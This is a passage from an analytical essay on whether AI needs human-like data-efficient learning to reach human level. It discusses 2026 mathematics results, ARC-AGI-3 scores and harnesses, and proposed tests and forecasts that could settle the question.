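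In-context learning offers a way around this, since a company could describe its procedure in the prompt and spend almost nothing on training. Forethought thinks in-context learning is already much more data-efficient than training from scratch but still has big weaknesses. It expects the method to improve a lot, probably once models can store internal representations as they work instead of only words. If that happened, pretrained models would meet the requirement for efficient learning, which would count against the stopgap claim.

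Current models aren't at human level yet. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He has argued for a year and a half that a lack of basic learning abilities holds models back at work. A human editor remembers last month's corrections and gradually learns what a client likes. A model can keep notes, as the models in the humanoid test did, but notes about a client's taste are a poor substitute for having learned it.

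### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

AI companies may not need to discover an efficient learning algorithm themselves. According to Patel, they plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find one. Synthetic data and expensive expert demonstrations would then be used to train those researchers, and could be replaced once they found a more efficient method. A system that can do every job might still need data-efficient learning, but that wouldn't stop anyone from building one, provided that AI research itself doesn't need it.

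Bouchard denies that proviso. Research is among the occupations that change most, and Bouchard sees no way for a system to do it as a human does without adapting to change from very little data. Patel used to think something similar. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he also pointed out that companies were paying to train models on skills like browsing the web and using Excel, which would make no sense if a humanlike learner were close. This is only weak evidence about what the companies expect, because a company that expects such a learner in three years can still make money from Excel skills until then.

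Forethought's September 2026 analysis is the most detailed defence of the plan. It defines parity as the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects the AI systems to be much worse than people at learning from little data at that point, and to make up for this by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. Research would then speed up, and the AI systems could look for efficient learning algorithms in several ways:

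- They could improve training from scratch. The human brain proves that a much more efficient method is possible.
- They could improve in-context learning.
- They could generate practice material from a small amount of real data, so that each real example teaches more.
- They could search many entirely new approaches in parallel.

Forethought admits that this plan has a problem it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. When AI systems invent something equally important, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, because the models need more data than that to master an idea. They might therefore fall behind human researchers on techniques that AI invents, even if they match them on older ones.

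This applies the practical case for the requirement claim to AI research, where the new technique is the task that has no dataset. Forethought answers that the AI systems could create the dataset by writing millions of worked examples that use the technique in different settings, though models often learn less from such text than from human writing. The systems could also avoid techniques that take too many resources to learn, but would then miss some good ones. Forethought expects the extra resources needed for learning and the difficulty of improving on expert data to slow progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if together they more than doubled the time the process takes.

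AI systems that need many examples to learn a new technique could probably write those examples themselves, as long as they can test them. They can run a program that uses the technique and check whether it trains a better model. Examples of good judgement about which experiments deserve a month of computing would be harder to write, and people also take years to learn that judgement.

A learning algorithm that works on tasks inside a data centre also has to work outside it. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text and later found it also worked for images, audio and robots. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory. Developers could look for this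 kind of transfer by developing an algorithm on mathematics and code, then testing it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems.

Reed answers that automated researchers couldn't tell a good algorithm for continual learning from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. Forethought seems to have the stronger argument here, because one can do a very wide range of tasks on a computer. But its examples show only that an algorithm can transfer, not that its data efficiency transfers too. Transformers work on both text and video but need enormous amounts of each. The same EfficientZero V2 algorithm learned many Atari games in two hours but made almost no progress in games like Private Eye.

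Forethought and Reed agree that the final system needs data from real workplaces. Forethought thinks a learner as efficient as a person could pick up most work in competitive industries within about a year. Reed expects deployment to be slow and expensive, with data arriving one industry at a time. If he is right about the data, efficient learning would shorten deployment more than anything else, since each customer would have to supply less data.

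### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In 2026, models trained on very large amounts of data began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

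Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly models have improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open Erdős problems, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. Since then they have produced hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades, and an AI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

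The models were trained on far more text than any mathematician could read. So a machine can do some of the most admired intellectual work without human-like data efficiency. It was wrong to defend the requirement claim by saying that data-hungry systems can only repeat their training data. Bouchard came close to making this argument in November 2025, writing that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubting that even a millionfold increase in training data and computing would change that.

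The results also weaken the argument from new tasks, since solving a new problem of a familiar kind evidently doesn't require learning from few examples. Every open problem is new, in that no dataset contains its solution. But proving theorems is a familiar activity with a huge written record, and a model can use a proof checker to test whether a step is valid.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable field because it has a large written record and answers can be checked exactly with little effort. Most of the tasks in the practical argument have neither advantage. A negotiator, for example, can't try 10,000 closing offers on the same counterpart. The results therefore don't refute the claim that AI needs data-efficient learning to reach human level at work that is specific to one place or new in kind, and that gives slow or unreliable feedback. They also don't show whether a model could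 have reached the same level in mathematics from only what a mathematician reads.

Toby Ord uses a different standard. Patel quotes him as saying there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, but he concedes that it has progressed more on work that depends heavily on checking, such as finding counterexamples, than on new theories. Ord's point still holds because a count of solved problems doesn't measure the ability to think of new ones, although most human mathematicians never start a new field. No one knows whether the ability to think of new problems depends on data-efficient learning.

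### From mathematics to AI research

Patel thinks the ability to solve well-defined problems matters more for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, and often care more about a new concept than about the answer to a particular question. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot in AI research. Patel gives the example of the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

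The search for data-efficient learning may suit such systems well. A developer can fix the training text at 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, and test which method best predicts new text. The test is objective, and each experiment takes little compute because the dataset is small. But a method that helps on a small corpus may stop helping on a larger one, as training on cellular automata did by a billion tokens. Predicting text also isn't the same as learning a job. Patel discusses a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is choosing a measure the systems can't game. He answers that prediction loss is a solid measure, and that researchers can add others that don't depend on a particular kind of model.

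AI already does a good part of the research at the leading companies. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. After three months inside the company, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. This evidence makes it hard to argue that a slow learner can't do useful research, though it doesn't show that such a system can make the conceptual discovery LeCun considers necessary.

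Lambert (2026) makes that distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. He thinks good ideas become more valuable when execution is easy. Patel would presumably reply that the transformer also looked like a combination of existing ideas.

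In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to build AGI. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he wrote that AI is at most a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

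He still thinks data efficiency matters. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and thinks missing learning abilities hold it back at work. But he used to treat inefficient learning as an obstacle, and now he expects AI to solve it on the way to human-level AI. He thinks a system can help invent learning abilities it lacks, because AI research provides enough objective measures.

### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

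Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard both think current methods lack something fundamental and that people's ability to learn quickly is a sign of this, but they disagree completely about what it implies.

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. In Bouchard's view, more data and computing can't make up for slow learning, and nobody knows how to fix it. Bouchard adds that progress in basic science is hard to predict.

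Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a scenario in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly and with very little computing power. He takes the brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to specify, so he thinks a few researchers could find it. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could then train a human-level system from scratch. The size of the sudden improvement would depend on how far existing algorithms fall short of the new one.

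The gap in data efficiency between people and current AI doesn't favour either forecast. It means that people use a better method or start with better priors, but we can't infer from it how long researchers will take to find a replacement for current methods. To estimate that, Byrnes relies on his beliefs about the cortex and Bouchard on the lack of visible progress.

Bouchard's number is much harder to defend than the reasoning behind it. If the missing discovery has the same chance of arriving each year, a probability of 1 in 1,000 over seven years implies a median wait of almost 5,000 years. A median wait of 100 years would imply a chance of about 5 percent over the same seven years. Bouchard could reply that AGI requires several discoveries, which would make an early date less likely, but justifying a figure this low would require confident knowledge of how hard those discoveries are.

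Byrnes's argument has a different weakness. A learning algorithm with a short description can still be very hard to find, and finding one that runs on little compute may itself take a lot of compute. The evidence that brains learn efficiently also doesn't show that they use as little compute as a graphics card provides.

Most forecasters fall between expecting human-level AI immediately and Bouchard's near-certainty that it won't arrive soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than a 50 percent chance. Erdil gives it about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil's estimate is at least 200 times Bouchard's, and it covers a shorter period.

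## Tests that could decide between the two sides

Byrnes and Bouchard can draw opposite conclusions from the same gap partly because most of the evidence fits both views. Evidence favours one side only if the two sides expected different results. Suppose LeCun and a supporter of synthetic data had each given a model a 90 percent chance of passing an exam. A pass would leave the odds between their views unchanged, because they change by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1. If LeCun had given the model only a 10 percent chance, a pass would multiply the odds against his view by nine.

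We also need to know how much relevant data the learner has already seen, because a model that learns a new card game in ten rounds may have trained on a million similar games.

A high score after heavy training on similar tasks wouldn't settle much, since both sides accept that machines get good at things they have practised enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model can get this practice even when the test questions are secret. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the test and trains on its own verified solutions. After millions of these puzzles, it has little left to work out during the test.

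The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests. It believes developers did this to the first two versions, deliberately or not. Those versions use grids of coloured squares, which models receive as digits. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed the model calling 3 green and 6 magenta. This matches the tests' colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the test or the colours.

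### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what they are. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

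The designers allow only assumptions close to Spelke's core knowledge: objects persist, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real things, and conventions such as green for "go". They also check that the games differ. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate programs, the games are probably too similar. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

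The comparison with people comes from 486 members of the public, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with at most 30 minutes per game. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but it accepted a game if two of the ten finished it, so a typical person might not. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model that takes a actions scores

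(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can calculate for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures data efficiency, meaning how much experience of the game a player needs, and not compute efficiency.

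When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

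The table combines scores from that analysis with the standard-harness scores in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness (percent) | Highest listed score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

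*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness rather than the model. But the harness gives no advice about the games. It lets the model remember what it was thinking a few moves ago, as a human player does, so testing with the harness seems the fairer comparison with people. Memory evidently matters a lot, because OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining and condensing GPT-5.6's reasoning had tripled its score.

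The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains a strategy for the games. It has existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. The researchers didn't change the models' parameters, but they used only the easier public games, reran those with low scores on another model or setting, and kept the better result.

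With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. This result is probably the best evidence so far that a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar task from as little experience as a person. However, the human players may not have been trying to save moves, since they earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer actions.

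### Human assumptions and lookalike games

A commenter on the LessWrong essay that Byrnes replied to criticises the ARC tests in general for favouring people, who are used to seeing objects. If this is true of ARC-AGI-3, the models' success is more impressive. But the models have probably absorbed people's assumptions about objects from human data, so their scores don't show how well they would learn in a world where those assumptions fail.

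To test whether people and models rely on similar assumptions when learning a game, researchers could rearrange the cells of the game's grid in the same way in every frame. The rules would stay the same, but objects would no longer look like objects. If this slowed learning by about the same factor for models and for people new to the game, both would be relying on similar assumptions. If it slowed only the people, the models would have a more general way of learning.

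Training on lookalike games is a bigger problem. The companies don't say how many grid games with hidden rules their models trained on before the test. Keeping the real games private prevents memorisation, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar ones to train on. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says only that the official leaderboard will discount such targeting "to the extent possible".

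A high score on one test may carry over very little to the next, as some results in ARC Prize's table show. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Heavy practice on the older puzzles would explain the gap, but so would a weakness at exploring or remembering.

The best protection is to train a model from scratch on a fixed set of data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained only on about 1,000 puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not their answers. The model solved 44 percent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are far below GPT-6.2's 98.5 and 95.8 percent, but we know how much data produced them.

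Open models don't automatically solve the problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without internet access. It keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules, and nobody trained its parameters on the test games. But it is built on Alibaba's Qwen, whose own pretraining was enormous.

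ARC-AGI-3 therefore meets the first condition for decisive evidence better than the second. It also doesn't test whether what a model learns lasts beyond the session. Four other test designs could fill some of these gaps.

### A child-sized stream of experience

In the first design, researchers train one general model only on what a child sees and hears, then test it for childhood milestones, such as expecting a hidden toy to reappear, recognising common words and understanding simple sentences. They compare the hours of experience the model needs to pass each test with the age at which children pass it.

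The result would support LeCun's side if a new learning method passed the test and ordinary transformers trained on the same recordings failed. It would support the synthetic-data side if an ordinary transformer passed after also training on material it had generated from those recordings. If every method failed, the result would support neither side.

Lin and colleagues' public competition covers part of this test. Entrants may train only on the 863 hours of BabyView video, and may not start from a network trained on anything else. If an entry closes "a meaningful fraction" of the gap in language understanding to web-trained models, the organisers will take it as evidence that the main bottleneck is the algorithm, but they don't say what fraction would be enough. The best existing method scored 53.6 percent when trained on this video and the weakest web-trained model scored 79, so closing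 half the gap would take a score of about 66.

Word meanings are hard to learn from video like BabyView. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues scored the match between words and images at 0.012 for BabyView and 0.916 for captioned photographs. Networks trained on about as much video as a child sees have so far done well at depth and motion but poorly at word meanings, so neither side has won. In a proper test, children would also do the same tasks as the networks.

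### A skill missing from the training data

The second design teaches a fully trained model a skill that its training data can't have included. Researchers could build a robot arm with an unusual set of joints, or invent a programming language, and measure how many hours or examples the model needs to reach the level of a human beginner with a similar general background. They should test it again a week later without the practice material, because Patel's claim is that models acquire lasting skills very inefficiently.

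If the model needed about as much practice as the person and kept the skill, the gap would disappear where it matters most for work, and the argument that today's data is a stopgap would be much weaker. If it needed 100 times as much, LeCun's side would be right about the gap. Showing that his architecture is the remedy would also require a JEPA to beat an ordinary model pretrained on the same data.

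Existing attempts cover only parts of this. Google DeepMind's smaller robot model adapted to a new body with a few hours of data, and GPT-6.2 Astra learned some humanoid tasks from five practice episodes. Neither company has said how much similar material the models had been trained on. Google ran a cleaner test in 2024 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With a Kalamang grammar in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But the test didn't measure retention, because the knowledge was in the prompt.

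Another way to guarantee that a skill is missing is to use old training data. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. They showed it a few Python programs and asked for new ones. It produced only very simple programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, they gave it a function that encoded a message, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. A modern model does far better, but its training data includes a huge amount of Python.

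### Many rounds without new human data

The third design tests Musk's hope that a model can teach itself. Once the test starts, developers would add no further human input, such as problems, ratings, demonstrations or corrections to the verifier. The model would generate problems, attempt them and train on the results for many rounds. After each round, developers would score it on hidden tasks, including some of a kind it had never practised.

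Many rounds are necessary because early progress looks much the same whether or not it will last. Suppose the first round adds 5 points and each later round adds 80 percent as much as the one before. The total gain after n rounds is

25 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

which can never exceed 25 points. After three rounds, the model has gained 12 points, compared with 15 if every round had added 5. After ten rounds, the difference is 22 against 50.

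Steady gains on the unpractised tasks would be strong evidence that generated data can keep replacing human data. A plateau on those tasks would favour LeCun's side, especially if a different learning method then kept improving from the same starting point. Gains only on the practised tasks would support neither side, because both expect them.

AlphaZero passed a version of this test for board games. For language models, the closest attempts are Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which both started from pretrained models. Some of Absolute Zero's gains in programming carried over to mathematics. The answers R-Zero generated for itself became less reliable over successive training rounds. The leading models' rapid progress in 2026 doesn't count as a pass because their developers kept buying expert data.

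### Writing from before a chosen date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A broader version would list later discoveries from many fields and measure how many the model makes and how many hints it needs. Unlike puzzles designed to test AI, these tasks come from the history of research.

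Success with today's methods would be strong evidence against LeCun's view that text-trained systems can't innovate. It would be useful to compare the model with a second one trained on the same old writing plus text that the first model had generated from it. If the second model made discoveries that the first couldn't, synthetic data would have done more than make up for a shortage of text. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only reflect how little old text there is. Talkie's corpus of 260 billion tokens is about 1.3% of the 20 trillion used for a typical large model. It is still about 1,000 times as much as an adult has heard and read, so even a successful model wouldn't be as data-efficient as Einstein.

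Michael Hla tried a small version of this test in 2026 with a model trained on text from before 1900. When given descriptions of the experiments that led to modern physics, the model sometimes produced a correct idea, for example that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but it did not work out quantum theory or relativity. The model was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger one could do.

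The person writing the prompt for any such test knows the answer, and gives some of it away by choosing which experiments to describe. Pointing to the right question out of 1,000 plausible ones supplies about 10 bits of information. Modern introductions and wrong dates can also let later knowledge into a corpus of old books. Researchers would need to search the corpus for such leaks and include questions about false theories, to see whether the model agrees with whatever the prompt suggests.

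Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It could provide more tests of invention than history does, but developers could again train their models on similar tasks.

### Predictions that could have failed

Few forecasts in this dispute are specific enough to check, though Musk's often are. In April 2019, he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. In April 2024, he expected AI smarter than the smartest human to arrive in 2025. According to Griffin, LeCun replied that this was certainly not happening. LeCun was right about the date. In March 2026, the best models still scored 0.5 percent on games that untrained people could solve, although they had almost caught up by September.

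Musk made another forecast in January 2026, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. That forecast is still open, and whether it comes true depends on what "smarter" covers. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra can beat most people at unfamiliar puzzle games but can't reliably load a dishwasher.

LeCun's clearest failed prediction was about what models can learn from text. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. Within a year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object.

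At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use present-day language models as the central part of an AI system. This is close to the stopgap claim with a deadline added, and it can still come true by January 2030. Nearly two years in, the systems with the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores are still built around large language models. His recent statement that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI is much harder to test, because it has no deadline and the leading models now also train on images and on their own attempts at tasks.

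Critics of Astra have mostly avoided deadlines too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He gave no failure rate or date, so almost any result would fit. It would be much more useful to predict that a named model will need more than 100 hours of practice to learn a job that people learn in 20.
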